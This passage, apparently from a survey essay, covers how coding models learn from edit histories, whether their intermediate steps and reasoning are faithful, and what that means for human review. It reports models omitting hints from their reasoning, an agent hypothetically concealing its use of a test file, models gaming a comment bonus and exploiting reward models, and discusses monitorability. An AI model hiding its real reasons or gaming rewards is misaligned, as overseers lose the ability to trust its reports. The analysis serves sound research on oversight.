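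A judge then checks each answer against 14 criteria, including whether the edit is correct, necessary and consistent with the developer's intent. Each answer must also follow 17 rules for valid patches, the format in which the model writes its edits. Thirteen cover patches that the editor can't apply or that leave a visible defect, and the other four cover patches that work but are wasteful. When an answer breaks a rule, a language model rewrites it until it passes, keeping the purpose of the edit. Separately, a model expanded 908 short or incomplete completions.

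In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight answers to each task, and each is graded pass or fail. The recorded edit now serves as an example of a good answer, which the model doesn't have to match. The same 14-criterion judge does most of the grading, alongside automatic checks. One check fails an edit if the program compiled before it but not after.

The Microsoft teams describe all this as quality control and don't discuss which human habits it removes. The table is an inference from how each stage works:

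| Stage | Habit it probably removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Session playback | Jumping between unrelated changes | The judge leaves out earlier edits with a different purpose |
| 14-criterion judge | Wrong repairs and random tweaks | An edit has to be correct and necessary |
| 17 patch rules | Copying a line in order to change the copy | Two of the rules reject added code that repeats the lines next to it |
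| Rewriting | Writing code in fragments | A model completes answers that stop too early |
| Reinforcement learning | Leaving a program broken while working on it | An edit fails if the program no longer compiles |

Most of the patch rules are unrelated to human habits. For example, a patch must name a file and line number that exist. People don't write their edits in this format, so such rules mainly catch errors by models.

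Temporary print statements are harder to filter correctly, because a judge may label the edit that adds one as unnecessary. The filter would then remove one of the few visible signs in an edit trace that the developer was diagnosing a problem.

People still influence the later stages, but more by judging suggestions than by providing edits to imitate. The teams revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds, using suggestions that developers had accepted or rejected. Reinforcement learning can also produce habits that no developer showed the model. When the teams tried a bonus for suggesting several edits at once, models learned to earn it by adding trivial comments.

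It is difficult to say how much the filtering helped, because the teams don't report a version trained on unfiltered sessions. They found that choosing recorded examples by simple rules, without a judge, failed to improve training. The rules let through some poor edits and threw out useful ones. The model correctly filled 53.9 percent of multi-line gaps in programs after fine-tuning and 75.9 percent after the first phase of reinforcement learning. That gain reflects the judge and the extra training as well as the choice of data.

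The results from users are even less informative about what the model inherited. With the final model and several changes to the editor, developers dismissed 10 percent fewer suggestions than with the previous system, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. In another experiment, the teams kept the same model and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form, which cut dismissals by 22 percent.

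### Edits to code that a model wrote

Many of the edits developers now make are to model-written code. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,614 such edits from 1,141 developers who had agreed to share their code. A VS Code extension saved each file whenever the developer paused for a second, and the researchers tracked each completion after the developer accepted it.

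Developers abandoned 31 percent of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21 percent of first edits removed the completion. Most of the other completions changed little. In 36 percent of cases, the developer had written less than 5 percent of the final code. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers put little effort into adapting AI-written code.

Their data cleaning may exaggerate this. To make sure each snapshot still belonged to the original completion, they required the two to be fairly similar, unless the developer had removed the completion entirely. Developers who rewrote most of a completion could therefore drop out of the data, while those who kept or deleted it stayed in.

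The researchers also tested whether models could predict the final code from the completion and the developer's first edit. On 15 artificial problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 0.71 and 0.69 out of 1. The best small models fine-tuned on the recorded edits scored 0.53 and 0.51. Making no changes after the developer's first edit would score 0.33, so the small models had learned only a limited amount about how to continue from that edit.

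The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. In 71 percent of their errors, the frontier models reverted the developer's edit to the original completion. They also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.5 for the fine-tuned models. Training on developers' edits seems to have taught the small models to trust those edits, sometimes too much, since in about a quarter of their errors they made no further change. Fifteen problems is a very small sample, though, and a comparison with much larger models can't show how much of this restraint came from the training.

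Copilot's designers had to deal with the same problem. The Microsoft model's prompt includes an instruction to avoid reverting the developer's last change unless there is an obvious error. Even so, one of the 25 respondents to a survey about the new model complained that it restored text they had deleted.

Neither collection includes much of what developers do between edits. p(doom)'s *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, which anyone can use for any purpose, is an exception. It records 25 people over six months, including every character they typed and how they moved between files, used the terminal and debugged. Navigation and terminal commands give some evidence of what a person chose to look at, which a model would need to learn diagnosis. But 25 people is a small sample, and p(doom) published no training results with the data.

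### An order of work without mistakes

An algorithm can also generate an edit history without recording anyone. LintSeq does this by taking a finished program apart and then reversing the steps. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) introduced it in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, partly because commits can be too coarse a record of how people write code.

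The algorithm deletes a random line and runs a linter, a tool that finds errors in code without executing it. If the deletion has caused new errors, it removes the affected lines and runs the linter again, until there are no new errors. It then picks another random line and continues until the program is empty. Suppose it starts with these five lines:

```python
numbers = [2, 4, 6]
total = sum(numbers)
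count = len(numbers)
mean = total / count
print(mean)
```

One possible run looks like this:

| Random deletion | What the linter finds | Lines left |
|---|---|---|
| `count = len(numbers)` | `count` is undefined in line 4, so line 4 goes. Then `mean` is undefined in line 5, so line 5 goes. | 1 and 2 |
| `total = sum(numbers)` | No new errors | 1 |
| `numbers = [2, 4, 6]` | No new errors | None |

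Reversing the run and taking the differences gives the training example:

```diff
Edit 1
+numbers = [2, 4, 6]

Edit 2
+total = sum(numbers)

Edit 3
+count = len(numbers)
+mean = total / count
+print(mean)
```

If the algorithm had deleted `total` first, `count` would have come before `total` in the history. Each history is a possible order of work, in which no line appears before the lines it depends on. But every edit only inserts lines from the finished program, so the histories never include a wrong divisor, a temporary print statement or a change of approach. Piterbarg and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on these sequences can't do tasks that require deleting code.

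The artificial order does seem to help models write new programs, however. Piterbarg and colleagues generated five edit sequences for each of about 88,900 Python programs paired with instructions. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on either the ordinary programs or the edit sequences, for the same number of training steps. Their tests included HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI introduced with Codex.

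A model with 150 million weights solved 9.1 ± 2.3 percent of the problems after ordinary training and 12.8 ± 2.6 percent after training on edit sequences, where the margins are standard errors. The gap is about six problems, or about 1.1 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so chance could easily explain it. With ten attempts at each problem, the scores were 13.5 ± 0.6 and 20.6 ± 1.1 percent, a much clearer difference.

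The pattern was similar for larger models. With one attempt per problem, a Llama model with 8 billion weights solved about 38 percent of HumanEval after either kind of training. With 50 attempts, it solved 64 percent after ordinary training and 83 percent after training on edit sequences. The main benefit is therefore more varied programs, which give the model more chances to find a correct one. Training on each program in five different orders may account for part of this.

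The order of the edits also matters. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted random groups of lines without a linter, the 150-million-parameter model's score fell from 6.4 ± 0.5 to 4.5 ± 0.4 percent. (Both figures come from tests with high sampling temperatures, so they aren't comparable with the 12.8 percent above.) The two datasets were the same size and had about the same number of edits per program, so the drop is probably due to breaking the dependencies between lines. A model could learn to respect these dependencies from human edit traces, but here it learned to do so from edits generated with a standard software tool.

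### Plans written after the fact

LintSeq adds an order to finished code but doesn't give reasons for it. The trajectories that Zeng and colleagues built from GitHub repositories, described in the first section, also include plans and thoughts invented by a model. The helpers that write individual files have only two tools, for reading and writing files. To keep the plans close to the real dependencies, the researchers gave the model each repository's file structure and a map of which files import which others.

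The search for better thoughts ran for three rounds, with two alternatives to each thought. The researchers judged them by the perplexity of the real code, a measure of how badly a model predicts it. (The section "Whether the intermediate steps are faithful" considers what such thoughts can tell a reader.)

To test the data, the researchers trained an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model on another 20 billion tokens. They reserved 12 percent of those tokens for the repositories, presented as raw code, trajectories with the original thoughts, or trajectories with the revised ones. The revised trajectories average about 12,100 tokens per repository and the raw code about 4,900, so a model trained on trajectories covers far fewer repositories in the same number of tokens.

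| Benchmark | Raw code | Original thoughts | Revised thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.8% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| APTBench, overall | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

On HumanEval, the model trained on raw code solved 57 problems and the one trained on revised thoughts solved 61. This gap of 2.4 percentage points is weak evidence, because the standard error of a single score at this level is nearly 4 points. A version trained on an existing data mixture without these repositories solved only 27 problems, so adding the finished code raised the count by 30 and adding the invented process raised it by another four.

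APTBench tests skills that software agents need, such as locating faults and planning repairs. Training on the original thoughts gave slightly better scores on it than training on the revised ones, although the revision had more than doubled the length of the helpers' thinking and made the code easier to predict. A thought may make the next file more predictable simply by describing it in advance, which would lower perplexity without teaching the model how to decide what the file should contain.

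The planning results are mixed too. When the task was to fix an issue, models trained on trajectories scored higher on planning than the model trained on raw code. On an open-ended planning task for research reports, the model trained on raw code scored 16.1, compared with 13.4 for the original thoughts and 10.4 for the revised thoughts. If the trajectories had taught planning as a general skill, they would probably have helped with both tasks.

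### Real commits and an agent's failures

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) started with about 10 million accepted pull requests from GitHub, which preserve at least some of the real history of human work. It arranged each one as a sequence, with the issue (if there was one), the relevant files and then the commits in the order the developer made them. A Qwen model added a summary and rewrote uninformative commit messages such as "fix".

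These histories are tidier than the actual work. The researchers inferred which files the developer would have read from the files the pull request eventually changed, so every bug search in the training data goes straight to the right files. The data also leaves out rejected pull requests, and it includes a mistake only if a developer committed it before fixing it.

The team also collected about 74,000 runs in which GLM-4.6, a language model, tried to solve real programming tasks and could run the tests. About three quarters of the runs failed, and the team kept those too. Overall, the runs contain much more trial and error than the pull requests.

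The researchers used both kinds of data for midtraining on Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion weights. They then fine-tuned some of the models on the successful agent runs. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified:

| Midtraining data | Fine-tuned on successful runs | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | No | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Agent runs and Python pull requests | No | 49.9 | 54.8 |
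| None | Yes | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | Yes | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| All pull requests | Yes | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Agent runs and all pull requests | Yes | 56.1 | 58.5 |

Without fine-tuning, adding the Python pull requests raised the scores by 6.2 and 7.7 points. With fine-tuning on 0.7 billion tokens of successful agent runs, 42 billion tokens of the same pull requests made no difference, and the full set added only 1.1 and 1.6 points. The pull requests helped more when the team fine-tuned on a smaller public set of agent runs, raising the 72B model's score from 38.0 to 46.4 percent. Human histories therefore seem most useful when good agent runs are scarce.

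Even those gains may not come from the order of the commits, since the pull requests also contain much real code and descriptions of real problems. To isolate the effect of the history, the researchers would have had to train another model on the same files and issues, with each pull request's commits merged into one change. The main ablations also add or remove the successful and failed runs together, so they don't show whether the agent's failures were useful.

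### How much of the benefit needs people

Some of the human contribution may come from choosing code, whoever wrote it. In *AgentPack*, Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.8 million public code changes that people made with Claude Code, Codex or Cursor's agent. They found that models fine-tuned on these changes can outperform models fine-tuned on older collections of human commits. Even where an agent wrote all the code, people had started the work and may have reviewed the results.

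AgentPack also has longer descriptions and larger changes than CommitPackFT, a well-known set of human commits. Its median description is 383 characters long, compared with 43 in CommitPackFT, and its median change covers 81 lines, compared with 4. AgentPack may be better mainly because agents explain what they are doing. In that case, human commits with equally good descriptions might work just as well.

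Training models to write correct programs seems to require very little of the human process. LintSeq's gains come from edits in an order that nobody followed, and most of the improvement in the Llama experiment came from finished code. For agents that fix bugs, another agent's successful runs can replace much of what pull-request histories provide. Human work is still necessary, because people wrote the underlying code, reported the problems and, in many cases, wrote the tests, but a record of how they did it adds little to these scores.

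The case for human recordings is much stronger when the task is to work alongside a person. A next-edit model has to handle half-typed lines, guess what the developer intends, and recognise when to leave the developer alone. Recorded sessions apparently prepared GitHub's model for this, whereas pull requests did not. An algorithm could generate any amount of unfinished code, but it would still need some evidence of which unfinished states people create and what they want next. The Pencil Code repair test also supports using human recordings, since real traces clearly beat artificial ones.

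Even in next-edit models, the recordings mainly supply situations for the model to respond to. The developer's mistakes remain in the input, but the filters are meant to keep them out of the target answers. A model trained this way may become good at predicting what a developer will want after a wrong edit without learning how the developer discovered the mistake.

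## Whether the intermediate steps are faithful

A coding model that works in edits displays a series of program states before its final program, and a model trained on reconstructed histories also displays reasons for them. Both look like an account of how the model arrived at the code. Such steps are faithful to the degree that they reflect what caused the final output. In practice, though, people use the word for three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

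| Claim | In the averaging example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The edits compose | Applying the three diffs to the first version produces the final function | Apply them |
| Earlier states caused later ones | The wrong divisor in the second version led to the edit that restored it | Change the second version and see whether the next edit changes |
| The stated reasons were operative | A note such as "`len` counts one item too many" gives the real reason for changing the divisor | Change what the reason refers to, and look for influences that it leaves out |

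The edits in a recorded trace are sure to apply in sequence, because a real program passed through those states, but edits that a model writes may not apply at all. In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained language models to repair damaged passages of text by writing explicit edits, such as replacing one span with another. Software could apply about 91 percent of what the largest model wrote, but the result matched the original passage exactly in only 5 percent of cases. Coding agents sometimes fail in the same way. In one run that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, an agent wrote a diff by hand that declared 77 lines but contained 81. The submitted file was cut short, and the program no longer built.

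Edits can also add up to a finished program without showing what led to it. LintSeq's edits always add up this way, but the algorithm generated their order by taking the finished program apart.

### What people can report about their reasons

A log of edits records that the student changed the divisor, but not why. Asking the student may not reveal the reason either, because people are often wrong about why they did something.

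The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

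K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. People can usually say what they are attending to while they work, and doing so mostly slows them down without changing how they solve the problem. Their reports are less reliable when someone asks them afterwards why they did something, because they may have to infer the answer.

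By that standard, Vessey's recordings of programmers thinking aloud are fairly good evidence about which explanations they considered. Commit messages are weaker evidence because developers write them afterwards, for other people. Even a think-aloud transcript can miss how an expert found a bug if the faulty line simply looked wrong to them. A model that learned perfectly from developers' explanations would learn how they justify their edits, which may differ from how they chose the edits.

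### Reasons written to fit known code

Reconstructed histories are further from anyone's real reasons, because a model writes them when the code already exists. In the procedure of Zeng and colleagues, the model that writes a project's requirements and plan receives the whole finished repository as input. The search for better thoughts then looks for:

z* = arg max log p(x | z)

Here x is the real code, z is a thought that comes before it, and z* is the thought that makes the code most probable. Suppose the next line of code is `return total / len(numbers)`. The thought "an average is the sum divided by the number of items" might give that line a probability of 0.60, while "next, return total divided by len(numbers)" might give it 0.95. The search would choose the second thought, even though it only restates the line and the first gives a reason for it.

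Zeng and colleagues describe the refined trajectories as logically rigorous, but the search checks only how predictable the code becomes. The thoughts in these trajectories are explanations after the fact. They could still be good explanations, and some may match what the developer had in mind, but the method doesn't select for that.

This doesn't settle whether the thoughts are faithful in a model trained on them. The trained model writes a thought before the code, and on a new project it has no finished code to explain. If it has learned to use the thought when it writes the code, the thought is one of the causes of the code. Similarly, students can use the steps of a textbook proof to solve a new problem, even though such proofs rarely follow the route by which anyone discovered the result.

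That reply is reasonable, but what it describes may not happen. A model could also learn to write a plausible thought and then choose the code from the task description alone. The benchmark scores that Zeng and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases, because training on the trajectories could raise scores in either. To find out, someone would have to change the thoughts while the trained model is working and see whether the code changes too. Even if it does, that would be evidence only about the model and not about the developer who wrote the original repository.

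### Whether the content of the steps matters

If models learn to use the steps they write, one might expect training on wrong or irrelevant steps to harm them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this with 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems, written by a reasoning model called QwQ. The solutions included long reasoning with checks and abandoned attempts. Li and colleagues altered the reasoning in different ways and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on each version. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks:

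| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Same number of solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70 percent of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, and most of that drop comes from a single benchmark of 30 problems, on which the model solved three fewer. But a solution with a wrong answer may consist mostly of correct steps, so this result doesn't show that the steps themselves can be wrong without doing much harm.

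The digits are a better but still limited test of content. If each randomised digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, then at 70 percent the correct digit still appears 37 percent of the time (the 30 percent left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time. The correct digit therefore remains the most common choice, as in the earlier examples of greedy decoding. Once all the digits are random, the correct one has no advantage, and the model ends up far worse than before training. Scattered errors in the content therefore do little harm, but shared errors like those in human traces might do more.

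In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a model on reasoning about the wrong problems. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the first model's 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* explored it, and the route. The second model trained on the same mazes and routes, but with each maze paired with the search record of a different one.

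The model trained with correct records solved 79.9 percent of new mazes of the same kind, the model trained with mismatched records solved 83.3 percent, and a model trained on routes alone solved 10.0 percent. On one kind of cave-like maze absent from the training data, a second pair of models solved 62.1 percent with correct records and 95.4 percent with mismatched ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote a program to check whether each displayed search followed the rules of A* and led to the route the model gave. None of the mismatched model's correct routes came with a valid search. The searches it displayed therefore can't be faithful accounts of how it found those routes, even though learning to write them had helped it a lot.

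Reinforcement learning can weaken the connection further. When the researchers rewarded only correct routes, one of the models trained on correct records improved its accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent on the kind of maze it was trained on, but the share of its correct routes with a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. One illegal step makes a whole record invalid, though, and a record with a single error may still have guided the model.

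It is unclear why the mismatched records helped so much. When the researchers mismatched only a small share of the records, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100 percent. A related position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that a model may need only a consistent pattern in the intermediate text, regardless of what the text means. Writing the record may instead help by giving the model more computation before it commits to a route. But in the Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, meaningless token sequences of the same length did not help, so extra computation is not always enough.

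Irrelevant steps helped in the maze experiments but did serious damage in the maths ones. This may be because each mismatched maze record was still a complete, orderly search, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems into a sequence that made no sense. LintSeq's results fit this pattern. Its invented order of edits helped models, but less so when the researchers deleted lines without regard to their dependencies.

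Neither experiment shows whether a model trained on sensible steps relies on them. The mismatched maze model managed without a relevant search, but the model with correct records may have learned a method that depends on its search. To find out, researchers have to alter a trained model's steps. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. How much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

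### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A model can rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits something that decided its answer. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Young reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

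Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The kind of hint can also matter. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent.

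These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. It may also arise because final answers are short and usually leave out most of the reasoning.

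A coding agent could omit a cause in the same way. If it found the expected output 4.0 in a test file, it might choose a divisor that produces 4.0 and then describe the change as following from the definition of an average. The description would be correct and the edits would fit together, but neither would show that the agent had used the test file.

Wang and colleagues studied the opposite case, where an agent states a false belief and seems to act on it. They analysed 400 runs in which four open-weight models attempted real software tasks. A language model extracted an average of 191 checkable claims from the reasoning in each run, and an agent checked them against the original code and documentation. At least 9.6 percent of the claims were false, but nearly all the successful runs contained false claims too. A researcher then searched each of the 188 failed runs for false claims that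 led to the faults in the submitted code, and found at least one in 127 of them.

In one run, the agent had to stop ordinary users from creating reserved tags on a forum. Its reasoning about whether the tags should be case-sensitive ended with "Probably exact". The forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so a user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. The fault in the code closely matches the belief stated in the reasoning.

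To test the link, the researchers replayed each failed run up to the point of submission and sent the agent a message correcting the false claim. The agent fixed the related fault in 162 of 182 replays (89 percent), typically by changing about 13 lines. Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims had caused the faults. That is probably true in many cases, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent could learn something useful about the fault from the correction whether or not the false belief had caused it. A control message that described the fault without mentioning the belief would show how much of the 89 percent depends on the belief.

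In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a fault. Sometimes the reasoning was right but the edits didn't follow it. For example, one agent listed a function it had to move to a new file, deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one.

### Changing an intermediate state

Wang and colleagues made their corrections at the end of each run because changing an earlier step could produce a final program too different to compare with the original. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalizes the more direct test, in which a researcher replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, has the agent regenerate everything after that step, and compares the new answer with the old one.

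The same method would work on program states. Suppose a model that writes diffs has reached the second version of the averaging function, in which both the loop and the divisor are wrong. A researcher could change the history in three ways:

| Change to the history | Code the model continues from | Next edit if it responds to that code | Next edit if it replays a familiar sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
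| None | Wrong loop, wrong divisor | Repairs both | Repairs both |
| Alter the second version by repairing its loop | Correct loop, wrong divisor | Repairs the divisor | Tries to repair both |
| Delete the second version | Wrong loop, correct divisor | Repairs the loop | Tries to repair both |
| Swap the first and second versions | Wrong loop, correct divisor | Repairs the loop | Tries to repair both |

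If the history includes test results, the researcher should run each changed program and insert its real results. Otherwise the model might respond to a mismatch between the code and the results. This table would not be much use for a model that writes whole programs instead of diffs, because the correct function is the same in every row. The researcher could instead rename `total` in the second version and see whether later versions keep the new name, although that would show only that the model copies from the previous state.

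Deleting and swapping make a useful pair, because the model continues from identical code and only the past differs. After the swap, the history shows that the student has already tried the other divisor and gone back. In an invented result, the model repairs the loop in 50 percent of samples after the deletion, changes the divisor in 40 percent and does something else in 10 percent. After the swap, the shares are 70, 15 and 15 percent. If p(e) and q(e) are the probabilities of each kind of edit e in the two cases, the difference is:

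D = ½ Σ |p(e) − q(e)| = ½ (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.25

So the history shifted a quarter of the probability to different edits. As a control, the researcher could include a history in which the student ran the first version twice without changing it. That history would have the same number of states as the swapped one, so comparing the two would rule out the number of attempts as the explanation.

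An effect of this kind would show that earlier states affect what the model does next, but not that they work in the way a reader would assume. The model might change the divisor less often because the history shows that this didn't help, or because it infers from the history that a more careful student is writing. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into models' earlier answers, later answers got worse, perhaps for the second kind of reason. To separate the two, the researcher could replace the abandoned divisor with a different mistake that the student made and reversed. If the model then went back to changing the divisor, it would be responding to what the student had tried.

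If the model also writes reasons, the researcher could replace "`len` counts one item too many" with "`len` is correct" and see whether the model still changes the divisor. If it does, the written reason probably didn't cause the change. If it doesn't, the written reason has some influence, but the model may also be responding to something it never mentions, such as the title of the assignment. To find such influences, the researcher has to change them too, as in the experiments with hints.

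No one seems to have published this test for a coding model trained on edit traces. Ross and colleagues changed the student embedding and the time of the next run, and both changes affected what the model wrote next, but the researchers left the students' earlier program states unchanged.

The nearest equivalent is Robinson's work on prose. Robinson's models keep a damaged passage in their context, followed by the edits that repair it, and then predict the text that comes next. The models predicted that text better when Robinson supplied a correct repair. But any edit in the context might help, so showing that a model uses the content of a repair also requires comparing the repair with an irrelevant edit.

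Tests of this kind can also fail because the effects are too small to measure. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) replayed agents that were searching for the files they needed to change. They used 1,901 replays to estimate how 190 steps affected the final result. About 5 percent of the effects were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study could still have missed real effects, because it ran only eight replays from each point.

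Reading the log is not a good way to find the step most responsible for the outcome. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a language model judge chose that step with or without seeing the steps that came after it. Seeing the later steps moved its choice later in 59 of 70 runs, by more than half the length of the run on average. The agent's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the shift came entirely from what the judge could see.

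An edit-trained model should be easier to test, because the researcher can measure the next edit instead of the final result many steps later. In the invented example, about 90 samples from each history would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in loop repairs from 50 to 70 percent. Sampling edits to such a short function would take little computing time, so the researcher could repeat the test on hundreds of students' traces.

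## What imitated processes offer human oversight

Testing whether a model's steps are faithful takes access to the model and many runs. Someone deciding whether to accept a coding agent's work usually has only the log. If the agent learned from records of people programming, its log may read like a colleague's, but that doesn't necessarily make its mistakes easier to catch.

### The case for familiar steps

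Small steps reduce how much a reviewer has to check at once. A teacher who sees only that the `average` function returns 3.0 has to consider every line. With the diffs, the teacher can see that the second edit replaced a correct divisor, and can reject that edit without studying the loop. Software can also test the code before and after each diff to show which edit changed the results.

A familiar way of working also gives the reviewer something to compare against. A programmer who fixes a date format normally changes a few lines in the file that handles dates and runs the tests. If an agent making the same fix also edits the login code, a reviewer may notice that this is unusual before working out what the edit does. When an agent works in a way no person would, every step looks odd, so the reviewer can no longer use oddness as a sign that something is wrong.

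Reviewing an agent's odd-looking steps works less well when many harmless steps look odd too. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 steps are harmful, and a reviewer flags 8 of them along with 2 percent of the harmless steps. About 4 percent of the 208 flagged steps are then harmful. If the agent has also learned people's detours, the reviewer might flag the same 8 harmful steps but 10 percent of the harmless ones. That would bring the total to about 1,007 flagged steps, of which fewer than 1 percent are harmful. An agent that imitates only tidy work is therefore easier to monitor than one that imitates everything people do, which is a reason to filter the recordings used for training.

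### The case against

A program can get worse even when every step looks right. For example, most people reading the diff for the third version of the averaging function would approve it, although it broke the empty-list test.

The larger worry is that reviewers will trust familiar steps more than they should. When a colleague adds a print statement, runs the program and then changes one line, a reviewer can reasonably assume that the colleague read the printed value. In the invented example used earlier to explain training, seeing one print statement multiplied the odds that the writer was an expert by seven. Suppose a model adds print statements 40 percent of the time, whether or not it uses the output. Seeing one should then not change the reviewer's odds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues may still multiply them by seven.

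When a person's work looks careful, that is evidence that they took care, because people who don't understand a program have trouble producing such work. A model trained to predict careful-looking work can produce it without that understanding.

### Rewarding steps or results

One response is to use process supervision during training, which means judging or rewarding a model's steps as well as, or instead of, its final result. An outcome reward, by contrast, depends only on the result, such as whether the tests pass.

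In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school maths problems to compare models that imitated human-written solutions with models that learned by reinforcement from final answers. Both got about the same share of answers wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, about 20 percent of those from the reinforcement-trained models contained a reasoning error, compared with about 11 percent from the imitation-trained models. The best system, which used a reward model to score solutions, reduced this error rate to 3.4 percent.

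The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in maths solutions that a model had written. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability pᵢ that each step was correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying these:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.10, the solution's score falls to 0.08. When researchers used these scores to choose among many solutions to each problem, the chosen solution was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent when they used a reward model trained only on final answers.

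This score would suit edit traces poorly, because a mistake lowers it even if the next step corrects the mistake. The student's averaging trace would score close to zero although it ends in a correct function. A model trained to raise the score would learn to show no mistakes, and would lose the examples of recovery that helped models in the maths experiments. A better rule for code would allow a wrong edit that the agent notices and repairs.

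Step-level rewards have since become less central than this early work suggested. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried them for R1 without much success, partly because it is hard to define a step and judge whether it is correct, and partly because the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Cursor applies the final reward to everything its model wrote. Microsoft's judge for Copilot does assess individual edits, which is a form of process supervision, though a model does most of the supervising.

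Some developers also avoid rewarding the reasoning text itself. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. Its analyses showed no clear loss in how well monitors could use that reasoning, but it still aims to avoid the practice because it expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less useful to monitors. Rewarding reasoning for looking good teaches a model to make it look good. Step-level feedback is a sensible way to improve reasoning, which was Uesato and Lightman's goal, but someone who wants to use the same text as evidence of what the model is doing has a reason not to reward it.

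### Steps people took and steps people approve

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made a general case for process supervision in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wanted developers to build systems from steps that people can understand and supervise directly, instead of optimising the whole system for good results. This doesn't require that anyone has ever worked that way. Imitation and approval are independent of each other:

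| | Someone judges the steps | Nobody judges the steps |
|---|---|---|
| People took these steps | Copilot's filtered editing sessions, though a model does the judging | Pencil Code traces |
| Nobody took these steps | Lightman's model-written maths solutions | LintSeq's edit sequences |

A model trained on raw student traces gets no safety benefit from the fact that its steps are human, because nobody approved those steps, including mistakes such as the wrong divisor. Approval is also limited because people can only approve what they understand. If they reject good steps for being unfamiliar, training on their approval starts to resemble imitation again.

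Approving every tool call while an agent works would also take up much of a developer's session. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. The agents made about 2 million tool calls in response to 229,000 prompts, or roughly nine per prompt.

### What training on results does to imitated steps

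Most coding models go through reinforcement learning after any imitation, so the way of working that users see is not quite the one in the traces. This training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p(h) be the probability that the original model works through history h, r(h) the reward for the result, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal outcome of the training is then:

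q(h) ∝ p(h) × exp(r(h) / β)

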